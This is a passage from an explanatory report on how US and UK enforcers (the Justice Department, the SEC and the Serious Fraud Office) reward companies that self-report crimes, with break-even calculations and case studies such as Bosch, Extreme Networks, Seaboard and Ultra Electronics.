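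In this example, a company that reports and gets a declination pays $20 million. If it stays silent, gets caught and earns the largest discount, it pays $32 million. On these payments alone, silence is cheaper on average unless the chance of getting caught is above 20/32, or about 63%. Under the 2016 terms, the smallest fine for a company that had not reported would have been $18 million, bringing the total to $38 million and lowering the break-even chance to about 53%. By doubling the discount for companies that cooperate without having reported, the department increased the reward for cooperation but also made silence less risky.

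The 63% figure assumes the best case for a company that stays silent. At a discount of 45%, the most that Albemarle and AAR obtained, the break-even chance is about 60%. It falls to 29% if prosecutors impose the top of the range with no discount, and a convicted company could also lose its government contracts. The table also leaves out the drawbacks of reporting, including the investigation, lawsuits and publicity (the department publishes every declination under the policy). Andrews and colleagues, who advise companies on these decisions, write that some stay silent because the government may never find out and because cooperation will still earn a substantial discount if it does.

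### Bosch, Campus Eye and Extreme Networks

Three cases from 2026 show how prosecutors have applied the tiers. Between September 2020 and September 2024, two non-US subsidiaries of the German engineering company Robert Bosch sold more than $70 million worth of sensors and software to the Chinese technology company Huawei. US export rules applied because the goods were made with equipment based on American technology, but Bosch had no license. According to the Justice Department's *National Security Division Announces First Declination Under the Department-wide Corporate Enforcement Policy*, Bosch's compliance staff were too poorly equipped to give accurate advice about the rules. The company also missed several warnings from other businesses.

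Bosch reported the sales, and in June 2026 the department declined to prosecute, partly because the company had taken disciplinary action and added trade-compliance staff. The department evidently did not consider four years of sales on this scale an aggravating circumstance, although Debevoise & Plimpton's *Bosch Declination Offers First Look at National Security Division's Application* (2026) treats scale and duration as central to how prosecutors decide.

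Although the Justice Department declined to prosecute, Bosch gave up its $11.4 million profit and paid the Commerce Department a civil fine of $36.2 million, more than three times the profit. Part of the profit it gave up was credited toward the fine. Even when prosecutors promise not to bring criminal charges, another agency can still impose a penalty.

Campus Eye Management provided billing and other services to an optometry practice and a surgery center in New Jersey. In the Justice Department's *Fraud Division Resolves Fraud Investigation of Eye Care Group*, prosecutors allege that from at least 2015 the practice's founder, E. Bruce DiDonato, paid doctors to refer patients who needed eye surgery. He then allegedly billed Medicare, the federal health program mainly for older people, for tests the patients didn't need. Sham contracts described the kickbacks as consulting fees. In December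 2021 DiDonato and outside investors formed Campus Eye, and he became its chief executive. The alleged scheme continued until March 2023.

The department announced on July 29, 2026, that it would not prosecute Campus Eye, which had reported the scheme and agreed to pay $1 million to victims. On the same day it announced a seven-count indictment of DiDonato. The policy is meant to produce this exchange, in which the company turns in the person allegedly responsible and avoids charges. The case also shows that a chief executive's alleged involvement does not rule out a declination. Prosecutors may have taken into account that investors had bought into the business after the alleged fraud inflated its earnings, though the department did not list this among its reasons.

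Extreme Networks, a US maker of networking equipment, did not get a declination. According to Morrison Foerster's *DOJ National Security Division Issues First “Near-Miss” Non-Prosecution Agreement* (2026), the company's Russian subsidiary filled 11 orders between 2018 and 2022 for a manufacturer of anti-aircraft missiles whose owner was under US sanctions. Some employees in Russia allegedly hid the customer's identity from the company's compliance staff. A whistleblower reported part of this in April 2022, and the company investigated with outside lawyers. It reopened the inquiry several months later, when more allegations arrived.

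In October 2022, during that second inquiry, an investigative journalist contacted Extreme with evidence that the employees might have acted deliberately. The company reported to the department a few days before the article appeared. About six months had passed since the first complaint, a delay that prosecutors have often accepted. But they decided the report came too late for a declination because Extreme made it in anticipation of press coverage.

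Prosecutors still gave the company considerable credit for having investigated in good faith before the journalist called. It had also produced nearly 400,000 documents and closed the Russian subsidiary. The sales had brought in less than $500,000. In October 2026 Extreme received the first near-miss agreement under the department-wide CEP, with a fine of $487,861 and forfeiture of the same amount. The agreement does not require a monitor, but it lasts three years, while the policy calls for less than three.

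The treatment of Extreme makes it more costly for a company to wait for a warning, such as a journalist's call, before reporting, but only by a limited amount. In the worked example, a company that reports early pays $20 million, while one that waits and then gets a near-miss agreement pays $26–32 million.

Timing seems to explain the different outcomes better than the seriousness of the conduct. Bosch sold over 140 times as much as Extreme and got a declination. Bosch's staff seem to have misunderstood a complicated rule, while some Extreme employees allegedly concealed what they were doing. That might also have counted against Extreme, but the alleged fraud at Campus Eye was deliberate too and involved its chief executive. Morrison Foerster points out that Bosch's report qualified even though the company had not finished its internal investigation.

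Agencies can also treat the same report differently. The Treasury Department, which enforces sanctions, fined Extreme a further $1.53 million. According to Mr. Sanctions' *AI Corner* (2026), a blog post on the settlement, the Treasury classed the violations as egregious but treated them as voluntarily self-disclosed. A company therefore has to decide separately, for each agency that might punish it, whether it is too late to report.

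Extreme came forward almost three and a half years before the department-wide CEP existed, so the policy can't have persuaded it to do so. Its case is still evidence of how prosecutors now treat late reports.

### The Fraud Division's priorities

Campus Eye's case came from the National Fraud Enforcement Division, which the department created in April 2026. On October 1 the department released a memo on how the division should handle companies. Law360's *DOJ Outlines New Corporate Fraud Enforcement Priorities* reports that prosecutors considering charges "must place great weight" on a new list of factors, which include whether a case involves government programs, threats to national security or immigration offenses. Prosecutors must also follow the department's general policies on corporate enforcement, according to MLex's *New US DOJ Fraud Division gets marching orders for corporate investigations*.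 So the CEP still determines what a company gets for reporting, while the memo indicates which cases prosecutors most want to bring.

The memo could affect reporting mainly by raising the chance that a company gets caught. Experts quoted in Law360's *New Fraud Division Flexes Might In Latest Enforcement Policy* expect the division to use data analysis to pursue certain frauds quickly, and to look beyond traditional health-care providers. The memo also tells prosecutors to encourage whistleblowers, according to *DOJ Corporate Enforcement Memo Directs Fraud Division to Encourage Whistleblowers* (Fuson, 2026), written for a law firm that represents whistleblowers. False bills to a government program leave a trail in the government's own records, so a company that submits them has good reason to think it is now more likely to be caught.

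Published priorities can also discourage companies from reporting crimes that fall outside them. Andrews and colleagues note that a company with a technical violation of little interest to prosecutors may be comfortable saying nothing. The company would be betting that the priorities stay the same until the time limit for bringing charges runs out, but Andrews and colleagues expect future administrations to change them.

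### Does bribery go unpunished?

The Justice Department first declined to prosecute a company under its department-wide Corporate Enforcement Policy (CEP) a week after announcing the policy. In a letter dated March 17, 2026, it declined to prosecute Balt, a foreign maker of medical devices, and its US subsidiary, even though its investigation had found conclusive evidence of bribery, according to Haynes Boone's *DOJ New Business Friendly Corporate Enforcement Policy*. The payments allegedly went through a middleman as consulting fees and bonuses, with fake invoices and personal email accounts to hide them.

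A company in this position has committed a serious crime. It gives up the profit from it but pays no criminal fine, and honest competitors that lost the business get no compensation.

The department responds that leniency for companies helps it punish individuals. When it announced the CEP, it argued that companies' reports let it pursue guilty individuals quickly, obtain justice for victims and deter white-collar crime without unduly burdening American businesses. It also promised to seek penalties against companies that do not come forward. Prosecutors made allegations against the people they believed had arranged the bribes in Balt's case, and against the founder of Campus Eye.

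That answer is stronger the less likely it was that anyone would have discovered the bribes without the report. The timing rules are meant to deny a declination to companies that were about to get caught, but prosecutors can exclude a company only if they can see that exposure was imminent. They can't identify a company that reported because its managers privately thought an employee was about to talk.

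The department's answer is also weaker when no individual faces charges. When it announced the Bosch declination, it mentioned disciplinary action by the company but no prosecution of any employee. Not charging anyone may be appropriate if the staff were confused about the rule, since a prosecutor would have to prove that someone broke it willfully. In a bribery case, where someone must have decided to pay, a declination without charges against individuals would be much harder to defend.

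## Credit for reporting and cooperation at the US Securities and Exchange Commission

The Justice Department's promise not to prosecute doesn't bind the SEC, which can bring its own case over the same bribes or false accounts. Since 2001 the SEC has had a published framework for rewarding companies that report and cooperate, but it has never said how large the reward will be.

### What a civil regulator can offer

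The SEC can order a company to stop breaking the law, hand over the profits it made by doing so and pay a civil penalty, but it can't convict a company or send anyone to prison. Credit from the SEC may mean no action, lesser charges, a smaller penalty or none, or just milder wording in the documents that announce the case.

A settlement without a penalty is still worse for the company than no action, because the SEC publishes an order finding that the company broke the law. Companies usually settle without admitting the violation. Since May 2026 they have also been free to deny it publicly, according to the law firm Quinn Emanuel's *Securities Enforcement Update* (2026).

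An SEC settlement can also trigger automatic disqualifications. A listed company may lose access to a faster way of registering new shares, and an investment adviser may be barred from serving certain funds. Quinn Emanuel warns that these effects can cost far more than the penalty. The SEC can waive them, and since September 2025 its commissioners have considered the settlement and the waiver together. If they accept the settlement but refuse the waiver, the company ordinarily has five business days to withdraw. This makes settling less risky, but a company has to decide whether to report long before then.

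### The Seaboard case

Gisela de Leon-Meredith was the controller of Chestnut Hill Farms, a Seaboard Corporation division that grew produce and shrimp. The division recorded its growing costs as an asset until harvest, then moved them into expenses as the revenue came in. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Gisela de Leon-Meredith* (2001), she made improper entries from 1995 to early 2000 that overstated the asset and understated expenses, which inflated profits. By December 1998 she knew the entries were wrong, and she made more of them to hide the problem. In July 2000 Seaboard's internal auditors asked her about discrepancies that had grown to more than $7 million, and she confessed to her supervisor.

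Within a week of learning about this, Seaboard's auditors had done a preliminary review and the board's audit committee knew of it. The full board then authorized an outside law firm to investigate. Four days later the company dismissed Meredith and two employees it believed had supervised her poorly. The next day it told the public and the SEC that it would restate its accounts. It gave notes and transcripts of its interviews to the SEC's staff, and it hired three new accountants to prepare the division's financial statements.

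In October 2001 the SEC ordered Meredith not to break the law again but did not fine her, and it took no action against Seaboard. The SEC (2001) explained its decision about the company in what became known as the Seaboard report, citing the nature of the conduct and the company's response.

The facts of the Seaboard case favored leniency. The restatement cut the company's earnings by about $5.3 million over five years, and by less than 10% in every year except 1999, when it had earned almost nothing. Its share price did not fall. The person responsible worked in one division and had deceived her superiors.

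Seaboard also had less to gain from silence than a company that discovers a bribe. A listed company that finds a material error in its published accounts has to correct it, so hiding the error would have been a new violation. The SEC acknowledged in a footnote that securities law already requires some self-reporting but, unlike the Justice Department, it can still give credit for a required report.

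The Seaboard report lists 13 sets of questions for deciding how much credit a company deserves. They cover, for example, how high up the misconduct went, how long it lasted, and whether the lawyers who investigated the misconduct had worked for management before. The SEC grouped them under four measures: self-policing, self-reporting, remediation and cooperation. The SEC also wrote that it was not "making any commitment or promise about any specific case", and that a company could meet every criterion and still face charges.

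Critics feared that the SEC was becoming too lenient on fraud. In its next high-profile case, in April 2002, the SEC fined Xerox $10 million, then a record, and cited the company's lack of cooperation, according to CFO magazine.

### The 2006 statement on penalties

The Seaboard report explained how a company could earn leniency, but not when the SEC would penalize a company. Congress did not give the SEC a general power to seek civil penalties until 1990, and the commissioners were sometimes split over whether to use it against public companies. They spent more than 40 hours in meetings on the question, according to a later SEC account, and issued a unanimous statement in January 2006.

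A company's shareholders ultimately bear its penalty, yet they may be the main victims when managers falsify the accounts. The SEC's statement (2006) therefore puts two considerations first: whether the company benefited directly from the violation, and whether a penalty would help compensate injured shareholders or hurt them further. Since 2002 the SEC has been able to pass penalty money on to victims.

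Seven more factors follow, including self-reporting and cooperation, remediation, intent, how many people took part, and how hard the offense is to detect. The case for a penalty is stronger when the offense is harder to detect.

Cox (2006), in *Statement of Chairman Cox Concerning Objective Standards for Corporate Penalties*, presented two settlements with software companies as examples. One company, which Lorman (2006) identifies as McAfee, paid $50 million. The other, which Lorman identifies as Applix, paid no penalty, and the SEC pursued the individuals responsible instead.

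SEC Actions welcomed the statement as a beginning but called its guideposts vague. The statement also makes it harder to judge from past cases how much cooperation helps. A company may escape a penalty because it cooperated, because its shareholders were the victims, or both.

### Tools borrowed from prosecutors

In January 2010 the SEC published a policy on individuals who cooperate. Under it, the SEC weighs the help they give, the importance of the case, the public interest in holding them accountable, and their personal record and position. An individual can sign a cooperation agreement, in which the SEC's staff agree to recommend credit, though the commissioners don't have to grant it. Staff also consider whether the person was the first to report, which gives an employee who took part in the misconduct a reason to report it before the company does.

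The law firm Miller Canfield notes that the SEC took several of its cooperation tools from criminal law, including deferred prosecution agreements (DPAs) and non-prosecution agreements (NPAs). Unlike prosecutors, the SEC files nothing when it signs a DPA, and it holds off on enforcement action for up to five years as long as the company keeps to the terms. The company usually has to admit the facts or agree not to contest them, and if it breaks the agreement, the SEC can use any admissions against it in court.

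A non-prosecution agreement is rarer. Past recipients include three companies that promptly reported bribery by their subsidiaries, in China in two cases and in Argentina in the third. Quinn Emanuel notes that the SEC tightened its standard for these agreements in 2026, from "limited and appropriate" circumstances to "exceptional" ones.

### The Enforcement Manual of 2026

That change came on February 24, when the SEC's enforcement division issued the agency's *Enforcement Manual* (2026). Between the Seaboard report and the new manual, the SEC had offered little guidance on corporate cooperation beyond occasional references in settled cases, according to Jones Day's *Key Takeaways from the SEC's Revised Enforcement Manual* (2026). The new manual keeps the four measures and explains in more detail how staff should apply them.

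Self-policing concerns what the company did before anyone discovered the misconduct. Staff look for effective compliance procedures and senior managers who set the right tone. The manual gives examples of good remediation and cooperation but none of good self-policing.

A company earns credit for self-reporting only if it reports before SEC staff learn of the misconduct from another source, and before disclosure or a government investigation is imminent. Credit will be rare once the media have covered the conduct or another regulator is investigating it. Under this rule, a company in the position of Extreme Networks, which reported after a journalist called, would probably get no credit for self-reporting, but it could still earn some for cooperation and remediation.

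A company that may have broken both criminal and securities law has good reason to approach the Justice Department and the SEC at the same time, since it could lose credit with one by telling the other first. In a speech published by the SEC (2024), Gurbir Grewal, then the enforcement director, said companies could approach the SEC before completing an internal investigation if they were open about what they were still examining.

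To assess remediation, SEC staff look at whether the company disciplined the people responsible, compensated those it harmed and promptly corrected its disclosures. Recovering pay from the executives responsible and hiring better accounting staff also count.

A company earns cooperation credit only for doing more than the law requires, so complying with a subpoena is not enough. It can earn credit by summarizing what its own investigation found, pointing SEC staff to the key documents, translating those in foreign languages, or sharing financial analyses by outside experts. Staff also consider timing, because early help often advances a case more than the same help later.

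A Cooperation Committee within the enforcement division oversees the program and is responsible for keeping decisions consistent. Staff are supposed to get its approval for cooperation agreements, DPAs, NPAs and requests for witness immunity. The manual doesn't require the committee's approval for an ordinary cut in a penalty, even to zero. In those cases staff compare similar past settlements, apply the four measures and make a recommendation to the commissioners, who decide.

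### Settlements that reduced the penalty to zero

A company can avoid a penalty even after deliberate fraud if it reports the fraud and cooperates. In February 2024 the SEC settled fraud charges without a penalty against Cloopen, a Chinese provider of cloud communications whose shares had traded in New York. Two of its managers had run a scheme to record revenue too early, and Cloopen had overstated its results for several quarters. According to the SEC's *Benefits of Cooperation With the Division of Enforcement*, the company reported the violations within a few days of starting an internal investigation. It then summarized interviews with witnesses in China and translated key documents. It also fired or disciplined the people involved, reorganized their departments and recruited staff who knew US accounting rules.

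GTT Communications, an internet provider, got the same result in September 2023. It had failed to disclose unsupported adjustments that raised its reported operating income by at least 15% in three quarters. GTT reported promptly and briefed the SEC's staff several times on its internal investigation, including before it reached final conclusions. It also identified key witnesses and helped arrange testimony from former employees.

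View, a maker of "smart" windows, paid no penalty for leaving out $28 million in warranty liabilities. The toolmaker Stanley Black & Decker also paid no penalty, after failing to disclose at least $1.3 million in perks for executives and a director. All four companies reported themselves, cooperated and remediated, so we can't tell from their settlements how much each step helped. The SEC also chose these cases to advertise its program, so they may not be typical.

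Settlements from September 2023 come closer to showing how much self-reporting lowers a penalty. The SEC charged ten financial firms with widespread recordkeeping failures. Perella Weinberg, which had reported its own failures, paid $2.5 million, while firms that had not reported theirs paid substantially more. But the firms may also have differed in size and in how badly they broke the rules, so the gap between their penalties isn't a reliable measure of the discount for reporting.

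### Can a company price a report?

Quinn Emanuel describes SEC credit as "discretionary and unquantified", even after the 2026 revision. The law firm Wiggin and Dana made a similar complaint about self-reporting in general a quarter of a century earlier, after the Seaboard report. Its *SEC Reveals Key Considerations in Self Disclosure Actions* says managers are hard to persuade to disclose because the benefits are "uncertain at decision time", while an investigation and bad publicity are likely.

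Suppose a company finds that it has overstated its revenue. If the news comes out, the investigation and lawsuits will cost $10 million, whether or not the company reports itself. If the SEC finds out on its own, it will add a $20 million penalty. If reporting eliminates the penalty, it costs $10 million, compared with $30 million for getting caught, so reporting is cheaper on average when the chance of getting caught is above 33%. If reporting only halves the penalty, it costs $20 million and the break-even chance is 67%. A company that puts its chance of getting caught at 50% should report in the first case and keep quiet in the second, but it can't be sure how much the SEC will reduce the penalty.

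A company can decide whether to report using a reasonable estimate of the benefit, and past settlements could provide one. Under the SEC's enforcement manual, staff should consider describing in each order what earned the credit. But they aren't asked to state what the penalty would otherwise have been, and without that figure nobody can calculate the discount. In its results for fiscal 2025, reproduced in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *SEC Announces Enforcement Results for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026), the SEC wrote that some parties' reports, cooperation or remediation had led it to reduce penalties or take no action. Unlike the Justice Department, it doesn't routinely publish its decisions to take no action, so the best outcomes are the hardest for other companies to learn from.

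The SEC defended its discretion in 2001 by saying that its overriding concern is what best protects investors, which varies from case to case. Some conduct may be so harmful that no amount of cooperation should spare the company. The 2006 statement adds another reason, since a fixed scale could lead the SEC to penalize shareholders whom the company's managers had already cheated. The Justice Department can promise a percentage reduction because the Sentencing Guidelines give it a starting fine, but the SEC has no comparable formula.

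Discretion could also let the SEC give less credit to companies that were about to get caught anyway. But a discount can only persuade a company to report if the company can foresee it. The SEC could publish a range of discounts for typical cases and explain any departures, which would help companies plan while leaving room for judgment.

Even a guaranteed zero penalty gives companies little reason to report if they have little to fear from staying silent. If the penalty in the example were $5 million instead of $20 million, the break-even chance would be 67% even with a full waiver. SEC civil penalties fell to $343 million in fiscal 2026 from $2.1 billion two years earlier, according to WilmerHale's *Numbers Tell a Story, Just Not This One* (2026). Randall (2026), in *SEC enforcement against public companies hits record low under Atkins*, reports that the SEC brought 16 actions against public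 companies and their subsidiaries, none involving foreign bribery, compared with 56 actions the year before.

Only 63% of the defendants that settled in those public-company cases had to pay anything, compared with an average of 92% from fiscal 2017 to 2025. The SEC noted cooperation by 53% of the settling defendants. Some that paid nothing may have done so for reasons unrelated to cooperation. With so few cases, the percentages could also easily shift from year to year.

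The SEC's leaders reject case counts and dollar totals as measures of success, but WilmerHale expects them to push for more cases. It also expects a new office that uses artificial intelligence to spot anomalies earlier, which would make it riskier for companies not to report. David Woodcock, who became enforcement director in May 2026, has promised that companies that report misconduct, cooperate and remediate will fare better than those that conceal it, according to Davis Polk's *New SEC Enforcement Director Highlights Division Priorities*, but he did not say how much better.

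## The UK Serious Fraud Office's offer to companies that report

The Serious Fraud Office (SFO) investigates and prosecutes serious fraud and bribery in England, Wales and Northern Ireland. It promises companies that report their own wrongdoing, at most, an invitation to negotiate a deferred prosecution agreement (DPA). A company that accepts still faces a charge, normally pays a penalty, and needs a judge to approve the deal, whereas a company that reports a bribery scheme in the US can hope to avoid charges altogether.

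### What a DPA costs in Britain

Parliament created deferred prosecution agreements in the Crime and Courts Act 2013. Once the SFO and the company have settled the terms, a judge considers them in private. The judge must decide whether the agreement is likely to be in the interests of justice and whether its terms are fair, reasonable and proportionate, and then gives any final approval in public. If the company breaks the terms, the SFO can restart the prosecution, a power it has successfully defended in court, according to Clifford Chance's *SFO taking a forceful but flexible approach to enforcement* (2026).

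The penalty in a DPA must be "broadly comparable" to the fine the company would have paid after pleading guilty. A guilty plea usually reduces the fine by one-third. Hilliard (2026), in *The Director of the Serious Fraud Office v Ultra Electronics Holdings Ltd*, the most recent judgment approving an SFO agreement, traces the larger discounts in DPAs to a 2016 ruling. The judge in the 2016 case allowed a 50% discount because the company had admitted the facts long before it would have had to answer a charge in court.

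Suppose a company made a gross profit of £20 million through bribery. If it was highly culpable, the English sentencing guideline starts from a fine of three times that profit, or £60 million, and the company also gives up the profit. Reporting would cost it £50 million. The last column gives the chance of getting caught at which not reporting would cost the same on average.

| Outcome | Fine | Fine plus profit | Break-even chance |
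|---|---|---|---|
| Reports, gets a DPA with 50% off | £30 million | £50 million | – |
| Stays silent, gets caught, loses at trial | £60 million | £80 million | 63% |
| Stays silent, gets caught, pleads guilty | £40 million | £60 million | 83% |
| Stays silent, gets caught, cooperates and gets a DPA with 50% off | £30 million | £50 million | 100% |

The table leaves out the other costs of a conviction, such as lost public contracts. But a company that expects the outcome in the last row saves nothing by reporting, and a very large company got that outcome in 2017.

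### Rolls-Royce and the 2019 guidance

Rolls-Royce, the aircraft-engine maker, did not report its bribery. The SFO approached the company after seeing allegations on the internet. Rolls-Royce then gave what the SFO called extraordinary cooperation, handing over about 30 million documents and giving up privilege over its interview notes. In January 2017 Sir Brian Leveson, a senior judge, approved a DPA covering conduct in seven countries over more than two decades. Rolls-Royce paid about £497 million plus the SFO's costs, after a 50% discount.

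Leveson accepted that a failure to report would usually count heavily against a company. He treated Rolls-Royce no differently from a company that had reported itself, because it had told the SFO about a great deal of wrongdoing that the SFO might never have found. That is a reasonable argument for leniency in that case, but other companies could conclude that they might get the same discount by waiting for the SFO to contact them and then cooperating exceptionally well.

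The SFO's guidance of August 2019 did little to change this. It described good cooperation in detail but warned that even full cooperation would not guarantee a particular outcome. A commentary on the legal-news site JD Supra called the lack of reassurance disappointing and predicted that it would deter companies from reporting.

### What the SFO has promised since 2025

The SFO replaced that text on April 24, 2025. Under the Serious Fraud Office's *SFO Corporate Guidance* (2025), it will invite a company that reports promptly and cooperates fully to negotiate a DPA "unless exceptional circumstances apply". It will only "consider" inviting a company that did not report, and only if that company's cooperation is "exemplary". Companies that report thus have a better chance of an invitation, but a company that does not can still obtain a DPA through its cooperation, as Rolls-Royce did.

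The SFO does not define a prompt report as one made within a set number of days. A company with direct evidence of a crime should report soon after learning of it. If the evidence is less clear, the company may first investigate to understand what happened, but the SFO does not expect it to finish investigating before it reports. Failing to report within a reasonable time is itself a reason to prosecute.

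A company's report to the SFO must cover all the relevant facts the company knows, the people involved, the countries concerned and where the key evidence is. That is more than earlier guidance required, according to the law firm Slaughter and May's *From fog to focus*. Telling another agency doesn't count unless the company tells the SFO at the same time or immediately afterwards, so a bank that files only a routine suspicious-activity report has not reported itself to the SFO. Reporting to another country's authorities for strategic reasons can count as "forum shopping", which the SFO treats as uncooperative.

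As in the US, a company earns credit only for help beyond what the law requires. It should preserve and translate documents, identify everyone involved, disclose earlier corporate crimes and explain how it has repaired its controls. If it runs its own investigation, it should discuss the scope with the SFO early. It should also tell the SFO before interviewing witnesses and postpone the interviews if asked, because early interviews can help suspects prepare a false story. The SFO also considers a company uncooperative if it plays down the offense, protects individuals, delays for tactical reasons or overwhelms investigators with unnecessary documents.

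The guidance doesn't define "exceptional circumstances", so a company with a very serious crime to report can't be sure that the promise covers it. WilmerHale's *UK SFO Offers Companies Early Dialogue but the Self-Reporting Dilemma Remains* (2026) points out that the SFO will judge whether the circumstances are exceptional, and whether the company was prompt and cooperated fully, only after the company has reported. Under the official code on DPAs, no company has a right to be invited to negotiate one.

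In 2025 the SFO also said it would "seek to" contact a reporting company within 48 business hours, decide within six months whether to open an investigation, and conclude DPA negotiations within six months of sending an invitation. It set no fixed limit for the investigation itself, which need only be "reasonably prompt".

The SFO revised its *SFO Cooperation Guidance* again on October 13, 2026. It replaced "will seek to" with "will", although the target for negotiations now applies "wherever possible" and runs from the day the company accepts the invitation. Lawyers for a company that is still deciding whether to report may now meet the SFO's Director of Legal Services without naming their client. WilmerHale thinks this largely formalizes existing practice and questions how much an anonymous company can learn. Lawyers who describe the case vaguely will get vague reassurance, and giving enough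 detail for a useful answer may let the SFO identify the client. The SFO has not explained how it will treat what it learns in these meetings.

### Privilege after *SFO v ENRC*

A company that investigates before reporting produces notes of its lawyers' interviews with employees, which prosecutors want to see. After a whistleblower alleged corruption in 2010, the mining company ENRC hired lawyers and forensic accountants to investigate. It held long discussions with the SFO, which opened a criminal investigation in 2013 and demanded the interview notes and the accountants' work. In 2017 the High Court ruled mostly for the SFO, partly because it thought ENRC could not have expected a prosecution before it knew whether there were grounds for one.

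The Court of Appeal reversed most of that ruling in September 2018. It found that ENRC had good reason to expect a prosecution when its lawyers did the work. It also held that work done mainly to avoid or settle a prosecution deserves the same protection as work done to fight one. The judges thought it plainly in the public interest that companies could investigate a whistleblower's allegations without losing privilege before going to a prosecutor.

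This protection, litigation privilege, resembles American work-product protection and has a similar limit. It applies only once the company reasonably expects legal proceedings, so notes from a routine compliance review may fall outside it. English courts also generally don't treat interviews with ordinary employees as confidential lawyer-client communications. A company that investigates very early may therefore have less protection than one that waits until a prosecution looks likely.

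Under the SFO's guidance, a company is not penalized for a valid claim of privilege. But the SFO calls a waiver "a significant co-operative act" and says that waiving privilege over interview records will "weigh strongly" in the company's favor. Under the earlier 2019 guidance, the SFO also expected an independent lawyer to certify claims of privilege over witness accounts. Refusing to waive privilege is still riskiest for a company that did not report itself, because it must show exemplary cooperation to be invited to negotiate a deferred prosecution agreement.

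### Ultra Electronics, 2018–2026

The SFO accepted a report from Ultra Electronics, a British defense company, that came after corruption allegations had begun to surface. In early 2018 a business partner of one of Ultra's agents in Algeria threatened to sue over unpaid fees and mentioned "dubious" payments. Around the same time, Algerian media began reporting corruption allegations. Ultra reported to the SFO that March. The US Justice Department might well have refused to treat this as voluntary, as it did when Extreme Networks came forward after a journalist's call. The SFO's current guidance has no express rule against reporting when exposure is imminent.

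The SFO opened an investigation within weeks and invited Ultra to negotiate in February 2021. In July 2022, late in the talks, Ultra disclosed suspicious payments linked to an airport contract in Oman. Its employees had discussed paying a "fixer" who could deliver a "knockout blow" to win the bid. Ultra said its own inquiry in 2015 had found no evidence of bribery there. The SFO disagreed with Ultra's analysis and broke off the talks that November.

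By then the investment firm Advent had bought the company. It replaced the managers, hired new lawyers to investigate further, and shared their findings under limited waivers of privilege. Hilliard approved a DPA on May 1, 2026, more than eight years after the report. The SFO's current deadlines would have prevented only part of the delay, because they still set no fixed limit on the time between opening an investigation and sending the invitation, which took nearly three years in this case.

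The penalty started from £6.8 million, an estimate of the profit Ultra had sought from the three contracts. The SFO tripled this, took off 45% for Ultra's admissions and cooperation, and then took off another 10% because the offenses overlapped. That left £10.1 million, plus £4.8 million for the SFO's costs. Ultra had no profits to hand over, since it never won the Algerian contracts and lost £31.8 million on the one in Oman.

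Ultra's discount was less than 50% because of its late disclosure about Oman. On the same calculation, the full discount would have brought the penalty to £9.2 million, so the lapse added only about £0.9 million. Its main consequence was more than three further years under investigation. A guilty plea with one-third off would have produced a fine of about £12.2 million, so the DPA saved Ultra around £2 million. It also spared the company a conviction that might have lost it government defense work.

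Hilliard gave particular weight to the fact that Ultra was, in effect, a different company from the one that committed the offenses. A company that reports but keeps the same owners and managers can't rely on that argument.

The SFO decided not to charge any individual in the Ultra case and charged none in the Rolls-Royce case. Brown and Smart observe in *The new enforcement playbook?* that prosecutions of individuals remain difficult. That weakens the case for leniency toward companies.

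### Failure to prevent fraud

Staying silent was also safer in Britain because companies were hard to convict. For most crimes, prosecutors had to show that the company's "directing mind and will", usually someone at the very top, had committed the offense. In 2018 a court dismissed fraud charges against Barclays under this rule, over money it had raised in 2008, even though the accused executives included its former chief executive.

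Bribery was already an exception, because since 2011 a company has been guilty if someone acting for it pays a bribe to benefit its business, unless it had adequate procedures to prevent bribery. Ultra faced this charge. A similar offense for fraud came into force for large organizations on September 1, 2025, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. A company is large if it meets at least two of three tests: more than 250 employees, more than £36 million in turnover and more than £18 million in assets. It commits the offense if an employee, agent or subsidiary commits fraud intending to benefit the company or its clients, even if no director knew, unless it can show that it had reasonable procedures to prevent the fraud.

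RPC's *Latest SFO guidance on corporate self-reporting, cooperation and DPAs* advises companies to consider both this offense and a wider general test of liability when deciding whether to report. Under that test, companies have also been liable since December 2023 for economic crimes that their senior managers commit within their authority.

Suppose the SFO has a 40% chance of discovering a fraud and could convict the company in a quarter of the cases it discovers. The company's chance of punishment would be 10%. If the new offense raised the conviction rate to three-quarters, that chance would rise to 30%. Silence would be much riskier, but 30% is still well below the lowest break-even chance in the table. The new offense also doesn't help the SFO discover frauds, and it doesn't apply to conduct before September 2025. A company with good procedures may decide that it has a defense and therefore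 no reason to settle.

### Results since the new guidance

Ultra's agreement was the SFO's first DPA in five years, according to the campaign group Spotlight on Corruption's *SFO secures £15 million bribery settlement with UK defence company Ultra Electronics* (2026). It isn't evidence that the 2025 guidance works, because Ultra had reported seven years earlier. A lack of newer agreements doesn't show that the guidance has failed either, since a company that reported in mid-2025 could easily still be under investigation. In June 2026 the SFO's director, Graham McNulty, called for more self-reports, which he said would lead to more DPAs.

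A commentary on the Ultra case published by Mondaq reports speculation that companies have been waiting to see whether the SFO has the resources to find their wrongdoing. Lawyers at Freshfields write in the Law Society's *The team at Freshfields look at the SFO’s guidance on corporate cooperation* that companies have little basis for judging what happens to those that keep quiet, because there have been few recent prosecutions. More convictions of companies that stayed silent might therefore encourage reporting more than another revision of the guidance would.

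### Plans to pay whistleblowers

Rewards for whistleblowers could directly raise the chance of discovery. The UK tax authority already offers informants up to 30% of the extra tax collected when it recovers more than £1.5 million, according to the law firm Linklaters. The SFO has no such scheme yet. Nick Ephgrave, its director until earlier in 2026, campaigned for rewards. He warned that Britain was losing evidence to the US, where about 700 UK whistleblowers had reportedly gone since 2012, according to Hogan Lovells, another law firm.

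A government consultation on an SFO reward scheme runs from October 12, 2026, to January 8, 2027. Under the plan in the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *Whistleblowing* (2026), people could qualify wherever they live or get their information. The government is also asking who should be eligible, whether to cap the payments and whether to make false reports a crime, according to Ward-Brennan's *'Moral hazard'* (2026).

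Lawyers disagree about paying whistleblowers. Some told Ward-Brennan that juries may distrust a witness who stands to gain from a conviction, and that rewards could damage trust inside companies. White-collar crime lawyers interviewed for *Corporate crime lawyers support UK proposals to pay whistleblowers* (Hodge, 2026) called payment "inevitable" and a significant step forward. Linklaters warns employers that, under the tax scheme, workers may skip internal channels and go straight to the authority. If SFO rewards had the same effect, a company might lose its chance to report first, but it would also have less reason to expect a crime known to its staff to stay hidden.

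## Internal investigations by outside lawyers

Before a company can report a crime, it has to find out what happened, and in a serious case it usually hires an outside law firm to investigate. The lawyers work for the company, but the evidence they gather may lead to prison sentences for its employees. In the *Stetson Business Law Review*, Dervan traces the first major use of such investigations in the US to the SEC's enforcement practice in the 1960s.

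### From the first allegation to the prosecutors' office

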